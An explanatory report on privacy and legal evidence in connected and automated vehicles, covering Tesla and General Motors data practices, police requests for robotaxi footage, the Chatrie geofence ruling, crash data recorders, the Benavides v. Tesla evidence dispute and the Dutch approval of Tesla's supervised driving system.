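In April 2023, Reuters reported that groups of Tesla employees had shared recordings from customers' cars with each other between 2019 and 2022. It relied on interviews with former employees. One video showed a naked man approaching a car, and another showed a car hitting a child on a bicycle. Some of the former employees said their software could show where a recording was made, which might reveal where an owner lived.

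Tesla had told owners that camera recordings were anonymous, but a recording's location can identify the owner. Although the examples above came from outward-facing cameras, cabin clips carry the same risk once employees can open and share them.

A Tesla owner filed a proposed class action in California the day after the report. By that September, Tesla had faced several privacy lawsuits, according to Axios' *Tesla ranks poorly on protecting customers' data, report finds* (2023), which covered a critical Mozilla Foundation review. Mozilla also warned owners that cabin video can reach Tesla if they enable data sharing.

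In the customer notice it updated in February 2026, Tesla still calls training clips anonymous and promises administrative and technical safeguards. It does not promise to log who opens a clip or to ban employees from passing clips to colleagues. Those two measures would address what the former employees described more directly than another assurance of anonymity.

### General Motors and the sale of driving data

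In January 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, accused General Motors of collecting drivers' precise locations, sometimes every three seconds, and records of hard braking, speeding and night driving. The case involved no video. General Motors had offered its Smart Driver feature as a way for owners to assess their own driving. According to the complaint, the company sold the data to consumer reporting agencies without proper consent, and insurers used the agencies' reports to set prices or refuse cover.

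General Motors ended Smart Driver in 2024. The FTC made its settlement order final in January 2026. For five years, the company may not disclose location or driver behaviour data to consumer reporting agencies. For the order's full 20 years, it must:

- obtain express consent before collecting, using or sharing data from connected vehicles, with exceptions such as sending a location to emergency services
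- let American customers request a copy of their data and ask for its deletion
- let them switch off precise location tracking where the vehicle allows it
- offer a way to opt out of the collection of location and driving data, with limited exceptions.

The settlement included no fine, though General Motors can face civil penalties if it breaches the order. The order binds only General Motors, so buyers of other makes cannot rely on its terms.

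The case is also a warning about cabin cameras, because a motor insurer would be at least as interested in a driver's attention score as in a record of hard braking. EU law blocks the sale of data from the mandatory distraction warning to insurers. American drivers depend mainly on state privacy laws, the company's promises and the FTC's power to act against deceptive or unfair practices.

### Guests, children and hire-car drivers

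The person who books a robotaxi may have skipped over the privacy policy, but friends riding along have not seen it. Alessandro Acquisti, a professor at MIT, told Neuman that it was unclear how much companies do to remind passengers that they are being monitored, and that most passengers probably never learn everything the data will be used for.

Tesla's *FSD Supervised Rideshare Terms of Service*, which cover rides with a supervising human driver, treat every passenger as agreeing to the terms, including those who did not book. This is unlikely to count as consent to filming in Europe, because the GDPR requires a clear and informed choice. It is also doubtful in the United States, where a federal appeals court refused in *Berman v. Freedom Financial Network* (2022) to enforce website terms that users had not clearly seen and accepted. Passengers who did not book have usually seen even less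 of the terms than the users in that case.

A company can still film guests who have no contract with it if it has another legal ground, such as a legitimate interest in safety. It should then limit itself to what safety requires and keep footage of them out of optional training. An announcement when the doors close would tell passengers about the filming, including those who cannot see a symbol on a screen.

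Children have less control over being filmed because an adult decides for them. Under Tesla's *Robotaxi Rider Rules*, guests aged 13 to 17 may ride if a parent consents and an adult stays for the whole ride, while younger children may not ride at all. But in its rider privacy notice, Tesla asks people under 16 not to give the company any information, a request that a 14-year-old guest can hardly follow in front of a cabin camera.

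In California, Waymo's safety plan requires under-18s to ride with an adult account holder. Where Waymo offers teen accounts, a parent can see the route, the live location and any incidents. That may reassure the parent, but they can also find out about a visit to a clinic or to a friend they disapprove of. Waymo also checks the age of riders who look under 18, according to Motor1's *Woman Gets In A Waymo—Then The Car Starts Interrogating Her*, so an adult who looks young may have to answer questions about their age.

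Someone who hires a car gets whatever settings the hire company or the last customer left. Tesla's notice also allows the company to share data with a fleet operator, employer or owner if the driver does not own the car, where local law permits. A Tesla renter can switch off cabin and sound analytics in the touchscreen's data-sharing menu, but has to know that the menu exists. Hire companies could reset these settings to "off" between customers, much as they already check the fuel or battery.

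## Answering police requests for footage

Police investigating a crime may want video from any robotaxi that was nearby, even if the car wasn't involved. In the United States, whether the company must hand over the footage depends mainly on the type of request. The company then has to decide how much footage the request covers and send it. Ideally, it also keeps a record of what it sent.

### Identifying the type of request

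| Request | What police need | Must the company comply? |
|---|---|---|
| Informal, such as a call or email | nothing | no |
| Subpoena, a formal demand for evidence | relevance to an investigation; no probable cause | yes, unless a court cancels or narrows it |
| Warrant | a judge's finding of probable cause, meaning good reason to expect evidence of a crime | yes, though the company can ask the court to narrow it |
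| Emergency request | a credible danger that can't wait for a judge | generally no; the company may choose to help |

Waymo says it generally requires a warrant or court order before giving police footage. Its co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, said the company would "challenge, limit, or reject" requests without a valid legal basis and could also resist overly broad ones, according to Gizmodo's *Waymo Says You’re Not Getting Its Footage Without a Warrant*.

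Waymo insists on a court's involvement when police request footage, but Techdirt's *Waymo Tells Cops* points out that many court orders lack the protections of a warrant. In its privacy policy, Waymo also reserves the right to disclose personal information in response to a "governmental request", or to protect its own or other people's safety and property. Requiring a court's involvement is therefore largely a company practice, which Waymo could change.

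Federal law restricts some voluntary disclosures. Uber's *Guidelines for United States Law Enforcement* cite the Electronic Communications Privacy Act, which bars the company from disclosing certain user data without legal process, subject to exceptions. Congress wrote that law mainly for companies that carry or store other people's communications, so it may cover a rider's messages but is a poor fit for street video from Waymo's own cameras. A stricter California law generally requires a warrant for electronic information held by service providers, but it is unclear whether this includes a robotaxi's street video.

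In an emergency, the company can usually choose whether to give police the data they request. Outside the United States, Uber asks police to identify the accounts and the type of data they need, and decides "in its sole discretion" whether to provide it.

### Checking and narrowing the request

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches and requires a warrant to rest on probable cause and describe specifically what police may search and seize. The electric carmaker Rivian lists such requirements in its *Law Enforcement Data Request Guidelines*. A judge must have signed the warrant, it must state that there is probable cause, and police must serve a federal warrant within 14 days of its date. A company decides for itself whether to contest a weak warrant.

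Police can limit a request for footage by place and time, as they did in Chandler, Arizona, after the driver of a black Jeep Patriot hit a cyclist and fled on 12 April 2019. Phoenix New Times' *Chandler Hit-and-Run Highlights Tech Companies’ Cozy Relationship With Police* (2020) describes the warrant that a detective obtained on 7 May. It covered video from any Waymo van within an area of about one square mile between 6 and 6:30 p.m., and the detective asked Waymo to look primarily for black Jeep Patriots.

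Waymo sent a clip of a matching Jeep on 22 May, but the number plate wasn't readable. The detective later obtained a warrant for Google data on phones in the area. Google had not responded by the time police suspended the investigation in November.

The description of the Jeep protected other people's privacy more than the limits on place and time did, because it let Waymo search its own recordings and send only the relevant clip. If police had asked for all video from that square mile, they would also have received footage of everyone else recorded there over half an hour that evening.

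In the EU and Britain, the company has a legal duty to narrow the request, because the GDPR and its British counterpart limit disclosure to what is necessary. The company must also be able to show that it complied, which is difficult without a record of each disclosure. In Britain, Waymo relies on the legal ground for detecting and investigating crime that the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 introduced. In Germany, Waymo and its German subsidiary are separately responsible for the data they each process to answer an enforceable government request.

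### How often police ask

San Francisco police were already treating automated vehicles as a source of evidence in 2022. Criminal Legal News' *Driverless Vehicles Are the Newest Mass Surveillance Tool of Law Enforcement* cites a police training document from that year, obtained by Vice, which said officers had used footage from the vehicles "several times". It also cites Bloomberg's count of at least nine warrants served on Waymo and Cruise in San Francisco and Maricopa County, Arizona, by July 2023. The true number may be higher because courts can seal warrants, and the count excludes informal requests.

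In April 2025, Los Angeles police posted a Waymo clip on YouTube of a human-driven car hitting a pedestrian and asked the public to help identify the driver, who had fled. Criminal Legal News reports that the police had obtained a warrant. According to 404 Media's *LAPD Publishes Crime Footage It Got From a Waymo Driverless Car*, the published clip was marked "Waymo Confidential Commercial Information". Once a company has handed over footage, it has little control over what police do with it unless a court has set conditions.

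Sources conflict on whether Waymo publishes its own count of requests. Criminal Legal News mentions transparency reports but gives no figure from them. Gizmodo, citing WIRED, reports that Waymo does not disclose how often it shares footage, but adds that the company systematically informs the public about requests.

The confusion may come from Google's figures. Neuman reports that Google received nearly 290,000 government requests worldwide in the first half of 2025 "across all its platforms, including Waymo", and disclosed some information in more than 80% of cases. But Waymo describes itself as independent of Google, and even if the total includes requests to Waymo, it doesn't show how many there were. Waymo most likely publishes no separate count. No general federal law requires one, so the public can't check how often the company challenges a request.

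### When police get no useful footage

In San Francisco, a thief took a Waymo to a yoga studio, stole men's shorts and left in the same car. Police served a warrant in April 2026 for the account details and for video from inside and outside the car. According to Carscoops' *A Thief's Getaway Waymo Had 29 Cameras Watching* (2026), Waymo had already deleted the cabin video, the faces in the outside video were blurred and the account did not lead to a suspect.

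Carscoops reports that the outside cameras always blur faces, which is hard to reconcile with Waymo's statement that its street data may include them. Perhaps the company blurs the images later, such as before disclosing them. It can evidently keep at least some number plates readable. Waymo gave police the plate of a car that fled after a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, according to Particle.news' *Motorcyclist Dies After Tempe Crash Involving Waymo Robotaxi and Hit-and-Run*.

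Other cases in the Phoenix area stalled. Focal News' *Waymo Hit-and-Run Cases Stall as Police Requests for Camera Footage Go Unanswered* (2026) reports that 43 of the 88 Waymo crashes reported to police there between September 2020 and December 2024 were hit-and-runs. In Chandler in 2023, a driver hit a Waymo with two passengers and fled. One passenger photographed the plate, but the case went inactive after officers repeatedly asked Waymo for video and received none. In Mesa in 2024, a Waymo representative cited privacy and described the other vehicle only as a silver Honda SUV, and the officer closed the case.

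Waymo was within its rights if these were informal requests, but its privacy argument is weak here. Another driver had hit a Waymo car, and a few seconds of video showing that driver's plate would have revealed little about anyone else. A former prosecutor and a researcher on automated vehicles suspect that Waymo wants to avoid exposing its own mistakes, such as braking for no reason, though neither offered evidence.

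Police can avoid part of the problem by asking the company to preserve the footage immediately and getting a warrant afterwards. Waymo would then not have to keep everyone's cabin video for months in case a passenger is later suspected of theft. Slashdot's *A San Francisco Burglar Escaped in a Robotaxi* quotes a San Francisco Chronicle report that police have gone further, obtaining warrants to tow "witness" vehicles to avoid losing their video.

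### When Waymo called the police

On 6 July 2026, police in San Mateo, California, detained two 15-year-olds in a Waymo. Police said they had been drinking and shooting toy guns from the car. Waymo's systems had detected the behaviour, and the company disabled the car and called the police. Police1's *Waymo calls cops on passengers, delivers them to Calif. police* (2026) adds that the toys were water bead guns and that the car stayed in a parking lot until officers arrived.

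The police made a high-risk traffic stop because they had received a report that people who might be drunk were shooting a "firearm" from a moving vehicle, a spokesperson told Neuman. The spokesperson said the teenagers could have left the car before police arrived. Officers released them to their parents without arresting them, but charges were still possible, depending on what the cabin video showed. Waymo did not answer Neuman's questions about the incident.

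Waymo reported this voluntarily, so its policy on warrants did not apply. The Fourth Amendment restricts the government, not private companies. A company that sees what looks like a shooting in its own car can call the police, just as a taxi driver can. If police had asked Waymo to watch particular riders, a court might have treated the company as an agent of the government and applied the Fourth Amendment to its monitoring.

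When police seek a warrant, a judge reviews the request before the company discloses any footage. With a voluntary report, the company alone decides what is suspicious and how to describe it. Waymo had good reason to react to apparent gunfire, but mistaking a toy for a firearm can get a passenger killed. An employee should check the video before calling the police, then tell them how certain the company is about what it shows.

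MIT professor Alessandro Acquisti told Neuman that existing laws cover a carrier's duty to report or protect. He worried that companies might use such duties as a pretext for collecting identifiable data indiscriminately. Passengers also can't easily tell what will trigger a call, because Waymo's privacy policy has only a broad clause about safety and property.

### What the Supreme Court decided about location warrants

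The latest ruling is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States*, decided on 29 June 2026. After a man robbed a credit union in Virginia in 2019, police obtained a "geofence" warrant, which covers everyone whose phone was in a given area at a given time. This one covered the area within 150 metres of the credit union. Google first searched its records for phones in that area, then gave police more detail about fewer people, and finally gave them three names, including Okello Chatrie's. Police received about two hours of his location data.

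The government relied on the third-party doctrine, under which people lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to a company. It argued that Chatrie had given up that protection for his location data by turning on Google's location history.

The Court held, by six votes to three, that police had conducted a search when they obtained the data. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) explains that the majority doubted that users had made a real choice, because Google's requests did not detail how much it collected. The majority also held that even two hours of location data could reveal deeply private activities. Justice Samuel Alito objected in the main dissent that the period was short, the place was public and the user had opted in.

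The Court left it to the appeals court to decide whether this warrant was valid, so it remains unclear whether police can obtain a valid warrant for data on everyone in an area. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson would have found a violation because no judge supervised the later steps, in which police and Google chose whose data to reveal.

### Applying the ruling to robotaxis

The ruling considerably strengthens the case for requiring a warrant for riders' location data, because riders can't use the service without giving Waymo that data for each trip. Before the Supreme Court ruled, Techdirt had feared that police could get such data without a warrant under the third-party doctrine. The government could still argue that a record of one taxi ride reveals less than data from a phone that reports its position every two minutes.

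The third-party doctrine hardly fits street video, because pedestrians have not voluntarily given Waymo anything. But American courts have long held that people have little privacy in what they openly do on a public street. A single clip of a junction is therefore probably like video from a shop's security camera, which police can generally accept if the owner offers it or obtain with a subpoena.

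That argument weakens as police combine more footage. In *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021), a federal appeals court ruled against a programme that photographed most of Baltimore from aeroplanes, because police could use the pictures to track people's movements over several days. A large robotaxi fleet films from closer range. A police request for every sighting of one person over a week would be much closer to the Baltimore programme than to a request for a clip of one crash.

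The Chandler warrant for Waymo video falls in between. It covered an area, as a geofence warrant does, but the detective was looking for a particular type of car, whereas Google's records concern everyone with an active account in the area. A request to identify every pedestrian in that square mile would be much closer to what police did in Chatrie's case. Companies that narrow broad requests in private talks with police should also consider Justice Jackson's objection. A safer process would let police see blurred footage first and require them to return to the judge before the company reveals any faces.

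Techdirt also expects police to invoke the "automobile exception", which lets them search a car without a warrant if they have probable cause. Techdirt wrongly describes the standard as reasonable suspicion. The exception might help police search a robotaxi on the street, but it doesn't oblige Waymo to hand over video from its servers.

### Hit-and-runs and protests

Police have a strong case for requesting footage after a hit-and-run, because the driver has left, the victim may be unconscious and a passing robotaxi may have the only usable picture. Using one short clip is also less intrusive than questioning the owners of every matching car. In Chandler, officers had searched the area for black Jeep Patriots and ruled out every one they found before they turned to Waymo.

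At a protest, the same cameras can record hundreds of people who have done nothing wrong. If someone breaks a window during a march, a broad warrant could give police footage of the faces of everyone on the street, along with the time and place. That might keep some people away from the next protest. Dave Maass of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned in Criminal Legal News that investigations of hit-and-runs "could easily expand to tracking protesters".

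Some people fear that police will use robotaxi footage to investigate protesters, but no specific case has been documented so far. During the 2025 Los Angeles protests against immigration raids, demonstrators vandalised Waymo cars, apparently out of anger that police could use their video. Neuman found no evidence that police had done so. Gizmodo reports that police have used robotaxi footage in protest investigations, always with a warrant or subpoena, but names no case. The lack of a known case is only mildly reassuring because Waymo seems to publish no count of police requests and courts can seal warrants.

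A judge can address both concerns by limiting a warrant to the few minutes around a specific crime, requiring the company to blur bystanders, and barring police from using the footage in other investigations. Those limits need to be in the warrant because the company can't enforce them after it sends the video.

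## Securing the data that shows what happened in a crash

Video from a passing robotaxi may identify a driver who fled a crash, but investigators need data from the crashed car to prove whether a person or a computer was driving it.

### What each record can prove

| Record | What it contains | Time covered | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event data recorder | speed, accelerator, braking, seat belts, airbags | 5 seconds before the crash, rising to 20 in new American cars | what was on the road, and usually who or what was steering |
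| Automation recorder | when the automated system went on or off, takeover requests, emergency manoeuvres, collisions | a running list with one entry per event | why the system acted as it did |
| Full sensor log | camera, radar or lidar data and what the software detected | often only seconds around an event | whether the person in the car was paying attention |
| Remote-assistance log | instructions from office staff, delays in the connection | each contact with the car | what the staff could see, unless the company also keeps their video |
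| Driver-monitoring log | gaze, hands on the wheel, warnings | depends on the manufacturer | whether an attentive driver could have avoided the crash |

American rules have long required event data recorders to keep five seconds of data from before a crash, with two readings a second. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, raised this to 20 seconds and ten readings a second in *Event Data Recorders* (2024). At 50 km/h, a car travels about 7 metres between readings at the old rate and 1.4 metres at the new one. NHTSA's research had found that five seconds of data often missed the critical manoeuvre in crashes at junctions or when a car left the road.

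Few cars on the road meet the new standard yet. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026) gave manufacturers more time, so the standard applies to a quarter of each manufacturer's production from September 2028 and to all of it from September 2031, with later dates for small manufacturers. The industry had argued that recorders would need more memory, and more backup power to save 20 seconds of data if a crash cut the electricity. The safety group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety replied that the changes were minor. The rule doesn't require vehicles to have recorders, but the group cited an estimate that more than 99% already do.

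The EU has required an event data recorder in all new cars since July 2024. UN Regulation 160, which sets the technical details, requires five seconds of speed data. EU law bars the recorder from storing the full vehicle identification number or anything else that identifies the car or its owner. That protects drivers if the data end up in a research database, but an expert who reads the recorder in a wrecked car knows whose car it is.

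These recorders can miss a collision with a cyclist. Under both the American and the UN rules, the main trigger is a change in the car's speed of at least 8 km/h within 0.15 seconds. If a 2,000 kg car travelling at 50 km/h hits a cyclist who, with the bicycle, weighs 90 kg, the car slows by only about 2 km/h. The recorder may save nothing unless an airbag or a pedestrian-protection system, such as a pop-up bonnet, fires. In the invented crash with the 1,000,000 loss, the automation recorder and the sensor log could easily be the only electronic evidence.

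The automation recorder is the better source for deciding whether the human or the system was driving. UN Regulation 157, which covers level 3 systems for motorways, requires it to record each time the system goes on or off, prompts the driver to take over, starts or ends an emergency manoeuvre, or detects a collision. It must also record the reason for a takeover request, such as the driver having left the seat. An expert still needs the sensor log to find out whether the software misclassified a cyclist as a road sign, because the automation recorder doesn't show this.

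### A takeover request and a crash, second by second

Suppose a level 3 car is travelling along a motorway at 90 km/h when it reaches unexpected roadworks. The person in the driver's seat is reading.

| Time | Event | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| 14:05:10.2 | the system issues a takeover request | 90 km/h |
| 14:05:14.2 | the warning becomes more urgent, and the person does not respond | 90 km/h |
| 14:05:20.4 | the system starts braking | 90 km/h |
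| 14:05:23.4 | the system switches off and the brakes release | 47 km/h |
| 14:05:23.9 | the car hits a parked works van | 47 km/h |

The complete log shows that the system drove until half a second before impact and that the person ignored a request for more than 13 seconds. Both may share the blame. But nobody could realistically have taken control in the last 6.5 metres, because the car covered them in less time than most people need to react.

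If a less complete record shows only the system's state at impact, that state is "off", and the crash looks like ordinary human driving. If the record gives times only in whole seconds, the system's shutdown and the collision with the van both appear at 14:05:23. The manufacturer's lawyer could then argue that the driver had already taken over, while the driver's lawyer could argue that the collision had shut the system down. UN Regulation 157 partly addresses this by requiring the recorder to preserve the order of entries that share a timestamp, but it allows the clock to be wrong by up to a second. The order of events can therefore become uncertain again when an expert compares the log with another device's.

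A five-second event data recorder would be misleading in another way, because its record would start at 14:05:18.9 and show a car that braked rather late, as a distracted human might. A 20-second recorder would cover the moment of the takeover request, but its speed and brake readings wouldn't show the request.

The reason for the switch-off matters as much as its timing. If the person grabbed the wheel at 14:05:23.4, they took control, but too late to make a difference. If the system switched itself off, that may point to a defect, because Regulation 157 requires it to keep operating while it waits for the driver to take over. A court should therefore look at everything from the takeover request onwards. Judging only by the last half-second would encourage manufacturers to design systems that switch off when a crash becomes unavoidable.

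### Who can get the data, and for how long

Legal rules differ on what data a car or company must store and whether an injured person can ask for it directly.

| | What the rules cover | How long | Who can get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, level 3 | position and time at each change of control, takeover request or malfunction | six months, or three years after a crash | traffic authorities; people with a claim from the crash, through the keeper |
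| Germany, driverless | 13 kinds of data in four situations, including accidents and near misses | authorities must delete their copy within three years of the vehicle leaving service | two kinds of supervisory authority; people with a claim from the crash, through the keeper |
| Switzerland | safety-relevant events while the system is on | depends on detailed rules | the keeper; police, courts and administrative authorities |
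| Britain | detailed rules still to come | 39 months under consideration | the government, by formal notice; wider access for insurers under consideration |
| United States | content and format of event data recorders, if fitted | no general federal period | the owner or lessee; others mainly with consent or a court order |
| California, automated vehicles | sensor data from at least 30 seconds before a collision | three years | an injured person usually needs the company's agreement or a court case |

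Section 63a of Germany's Road Traffic Act covers level 3 cars. The motoring club ADAC complained in *Fahrmodusspeicher für automatisierte Fahrfunktionen* (2019) that nobody had settled where the data should be stored or how people entitled to them would get them in practice. A right to the data is of little use if the only copy was in a wrecked car that has since been scrapped.

Section 1g of the *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (Bundesministerium der Justiz und für Verbraucherschutz, 1909, as amended in May 2026) covers driverless vehicles. The keeper must store data including position, speed, acceleration, software version, weather, connection delays and commands from outside. This duty applies when the human supervisor intervenes, when there is a conflict such as an accident or near miss, when the vehicle makes an unplanned lane change or swerve, and when operation is disrupted. A claimant could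 therefore find out whether a supervisor in the office had approved a manoeuvre shortly before the crash. The list doesn't include camera footage, so an injured cyclist can't use this section to demand it.

In a comment on the draft law, the professional association of German data protection officers, BvD (2021), warned that an open-ended duty to store data would allow continuous recording and detailed profiles of people's movements. It wanted an exhaustive list of the occasions for storage, or of those on which storage was forbidden. Freshfields' *Amendments to Germany's laws on autonomous driving* (2021) reported that the Federal Ministry of Justice had also rejected an early version that would have allowed the security authorities to receive vehicle data, including locations. The final section 1g names the four situations and gives supervisory authorities access only for defined tasks.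 It does not expressly forbid a keeper from storing more, so the GDPR has to set that limit.

Switzerland's Ordinance on Automated Driving, in force since March 2025, takes a narrower approach. According to Baeriswyl, the automation recorder works only while the system is on, and it must be impossible to turn off during that time. Each entry gives the type of event, any reason, the date and time, and, for driverless vehicles, the position. The keeper can read the data through a standardised interface. If somebody else made the journey, the keeper needs either that person's consent or a legitimate interest connected with an accident or traffic offence. This stops a parent or employer from using the recorder to check up on someone.

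Swiss law primarily gives other parties access to the data, so an injured pedestrian would probably have to go through the police or a court. Baeriswyl considers most entries technical rather than personal because they describe the system's behaviour. An entry showing that the driver was absent or not wearing a seat belt is personal, as is the location of a robotaxi whose passenger the company can identify.

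In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the government make data collection and sharing a condition of authorising a vehicle. The government can also demand information from the authorised self-driving entity, which is the company responsible for how the vehicle drives, or from a licensed operator. An injured person cannot use these powers directly.

Slaughter and May's *Shaping the Future of Automated Vehicles* reports that, under options in the government's December 2025 call for evidence, Britain may follow the UN model for automation recorders and require more detailed sensor data after serious incidents. Britain is also considering the 39-month storage period that its law reform advisers proposed. To save space, the car could store each timestamp as a short piece of text.

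Insurers may get wider access to data to analyse incidents, model risks and set prices, although manufacturers want any sharing to be proportionate. There should be separate rules for each purpose. An insurer that has to pay a victim quickly needs to know whether the system was on, but it doesn't need records of every customer's daily journeys for that. The General Motors case showed the risks of insurers using driving data to set prices.

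In the United States, the Driver Privacy Act of 2015 makes event data recorder data the property of the vehicle's owner or, for a leased vehicle, the lessee. Others generally need consent or a court order to access it, with exceptions for federal safety investigations, emergency medical care and anonymous research. This rule makes sense for a family car, but a robotaxi's owner may be the company the victim is suing, in which case the rule protects the defendant's data. The Act covers only the event data recorder, not video stored on a manufacturer's servers.

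A victim usually obtains the rest of the data through discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant evidence. Companies must preserve evidence once they can reasonably expect a lawsuit. If a company loses electronic data because it failed to take reasonable care, federal courts can order measures to repair the harm to the other side. They can impose the harshest penalties, such as deciding the case against the company, only if it meant to deprive the other side of the evidence.

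### The missing crash data in Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, a Tesla Model S using Autopilot, a driver assistance system, ran through a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked car. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injured Dillon Angulo, who were both standing beside the parked car. The driver had been reaching for his phone.

After a crash, a Tesla's computer sends the company a file of video and system data, called a snapshot. Tesla can use the snapshot to make an "augmented video", which shows what the software detected and planned. *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, describes how Benavides's family and Angulo began trying to get this file in May 2023. Tesla found video from the front camera and some diagnostic data, but no snapshot. It had searched its index for the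 identification numbers of the car's computer and the trip, found neither, and concluded that the car had never sent the file.

The Florida Highway Patrol still had the car's two computers. The plaintiffs' lawyers obtained them in August 2024, and both sides inspected them that October. Tesla recovered additional log data but no snapshot. The plaintiffs then gave a copy of the Autopilot computer's memory to a hacker known as greentheonly, who found the snapshot within minutes, according to Thadani and Siddiqui's *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash*. The hacker also found confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot moments after the crash. The car had then marked its own copy for deletion, as Teslas routinely do, but nothing had overwritten it.

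In November 2024, Tesla's lawyers still denied that the company had received the snapshot, according to a letter quoted in *Paint It Black* (Kushner, 2026). Tesla later admitted that the data had been on its servers all along. The manager of its Autopilot team testified that somebody had most likely deleted the snapshot from the servers, probably along with a large batch of other files. Both accounts can be true if the deletion removed the assembled file or its index entry but left the data elsewhere on the servers.

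The police had nearly found the snapshot much earlier. In June 2019, an investigator took both computers to a Tesla service centre, where a technician told him the data were corrupted. The technician later swore that he had never powered up the Autopilot computer, but Tesla withdrew that account after finding evidence that he had. Powering it up could have endangered the evidence. The plaintiffs' forensic engineer told Thadani and Siddiqui that switching on the computer starts automatic processes, such as software updates, in the same memory that holds the crash data.

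The plaintiffs accused Tesla of deliberately hiding and trying to destroy evidence. They asked Judge Beth Bloom to decide the case in their favour, or at least to treat the car as defective. On 14 April 2025 she refused both requests. She found that Tesla had been negligent, but there was not enough evidence that it had acted deliberately. The plaintiffs also had the data by then, three months before the trial. She ordered Tesla to pay their reasonable costs for obtaining and analysing the snapshot and the augmented video, including fees for lawyers and experts.

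Both sides relied on the recovered data at trial. The video showed that the car detected the parked vehicle from about 52 metres and a pedestrian from about 35. At roughly 100 km/h, it would reach them in 1.9 and 1.3 seconds. Tesla's lawyer argued that an attentive driver would have had time to react, and the plaintiffs argued that the system had failed to warn the driver. The log data that Tesla supplied late could matter even more because, according to the plaintiffs, it showed that the radar had detected the parked car from over 107 metres, almost four seconds before impact.

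The judge upheld the $243 million verdict that followed, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), and Tesla is appealing. Tesla called the data dispute irrelevant in a motion after the trial, but a person familiar with the company's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that the dispute had probably had a significant effect on the jury.

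A judge can be harsher when a company ignores clear orders. CleanTechnica (2025) reports that in a separate Florida case about test records, a state judge found in October 2025 that Tesla had wilfully or deliberately disregarded two orders from 2023. But missing data don't prove that a company deleted them. Lawyers in a Texas case against Tesla first alleged that it had probably deleted Autopilot data, then told Kushner's publication that they had found otherwise.

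Anyone seriously injured by such a car should act before the vehicle goes to a repair shop or scrapyard. Philip Koopman, an expert on automated vehicle safety, advises in Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla’s Liability in Crash Case* (2025) making sure that nobody touches the computer and documenting who handles it. A letter to the company and the keeper should ask them to:

- leave the car's computers switched off until an independent expert has copied their memory
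- preserve everything the car sent, along with the server records of its receipt and any deletion
- keep the automation, remote-assistance and driver-monitoring logs and note the software version
- save video from other vehicles in the same fleet that were nearby.

Victims can't count on a hacker to recover data that a poor search missed. Greentheonly told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla had since restricted access to crash data so tightly that the same recovery would no longer work.

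### Deleting footage without destroying evidence

Privacy law pushes companies to delete street footage early, but a crash victim may not realize for weeks that the footage matters. Someone in intensive care with a head injury can't send a letter asking the company to preserve it, and a company that deletes it on schedule in the meantime may have done nothing wrong.

Under the GDPR, a company does not have to erase personal data that it needs for a legal claim. Once the company no longer needs the footage, an injured cyclist who appears in it can require the company to keep it for the cyclist's own claim. Britain's version of the GDPR has the same rule. This right is worth using, but it doesn't help if the car has already overwritten the footage.

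Germany's rule for level 3 cars avoids that problem by automatically extending storage from six months to three years if there is a crash. This works for a list of times and positions that contains no pictures of passers-by. Britain's proposed 39 months would be simpler, since the company would not need to recognise that a crash had happened. Keeping such a log for every journey reduces privacy if it includes positions. For most claims, the times when the system went on and off would be enough, and positions could be logged only for crashes and takeover requests.

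California has the most useful model for sensor data. Section 38750 of its Vehicle Code requires a separate device to record at least the 30 seconds before a collision in automated mode, and the recording must be kept for three years. The rule covers any collision with a person, however little the car's speed changes. It takes some privacy from bystanders recorded before a collision, but not from people on uneventful journeys. Thirty seconds is also long enough to include the whole takeover sequence in the hypothetical motorway example.

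The general American approach relies more on penalties after the event, and Benavides shows their limits. Tesla had to pay the plaintiffs' expenses for its negligence, a modest deterrent for a company facing a claim worth hundreds of millions of dollars. If nobody had recovered the snapshot, the plaintiffs would have had to go to trial without it.

A robotaxi's sensors can miss a light collision. To preserve evidence in these cases, lawmakers could require the operator to keep the relevant footage as soon as the police, a hospital or a victim reports a possible collision, and to delete it after a few months if nobody makes a claim. The operator would need only the place and approximate time to find the right car. Staff should not be able to watch the saved footage for purposes unrelated to the reported collision.

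## Deciding who counts as the driver, for traffic tickets and prosecutions

Crash data can show whether a person or a computer was driving, but not who should get the speeding ticket. With driver assistance, the person in the driver's seat is always the legal driver. With an automated driving system, who counts as the driver depends on the country and, in the United States, on the state.

### Driver assistance and the Dutch approval of Tesla's system

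On 10 April 2026, the Dutch vehicle authority RDW approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) for use in the Netherlands. The system steers, brakes and changes speed in towns as well as on motorways, and the driver may take both hands off the wheel. The Finnish transport agency Traficom (2026) stresses that it is still driver assistance. The person in the driver's seat is responsible if the car runs a red light.

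RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* reports more than 3,000 hours of testing the system on test tracks and public roads. The authority says it approved the system mainly because it strictly monitors the driver, which the authority considers enough to make it at least as safe as other driver assistance. It requires monthly instead of yearly reports on how the system performs and can order measures if the data show a problem.

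RDW also reports that nearly 40,000 Teslas have driven about 24 million kilometres with the system "without any relevant incidents". That is encouraging about everyday errors but is little evidence about deaths, because ordinary cars would cause only about 0.1 deaths over that distance, at a rate of roughly five road deaths per billion kilometres.

Traficom doubts whether drivers can do what the law expects of them. A driver whose hands are in their lap must first reach for a wheel that may be turning. Because the system sometimes reacts faster than a person, the driver also has to anticipate its mistakes. A court will still treat them as the driver, even if an attentive person would have had little chance of correcting a sudden swerve.

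The driver is liable for any speeding fine. The original approval let drivers set the system to exceed the detected limit by up to 50%, but in November RDW approved Tesla's request to cut this to 10% (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*). The highest setting in a 50 km/h zone therefore falls from 75 to 55 km/h.

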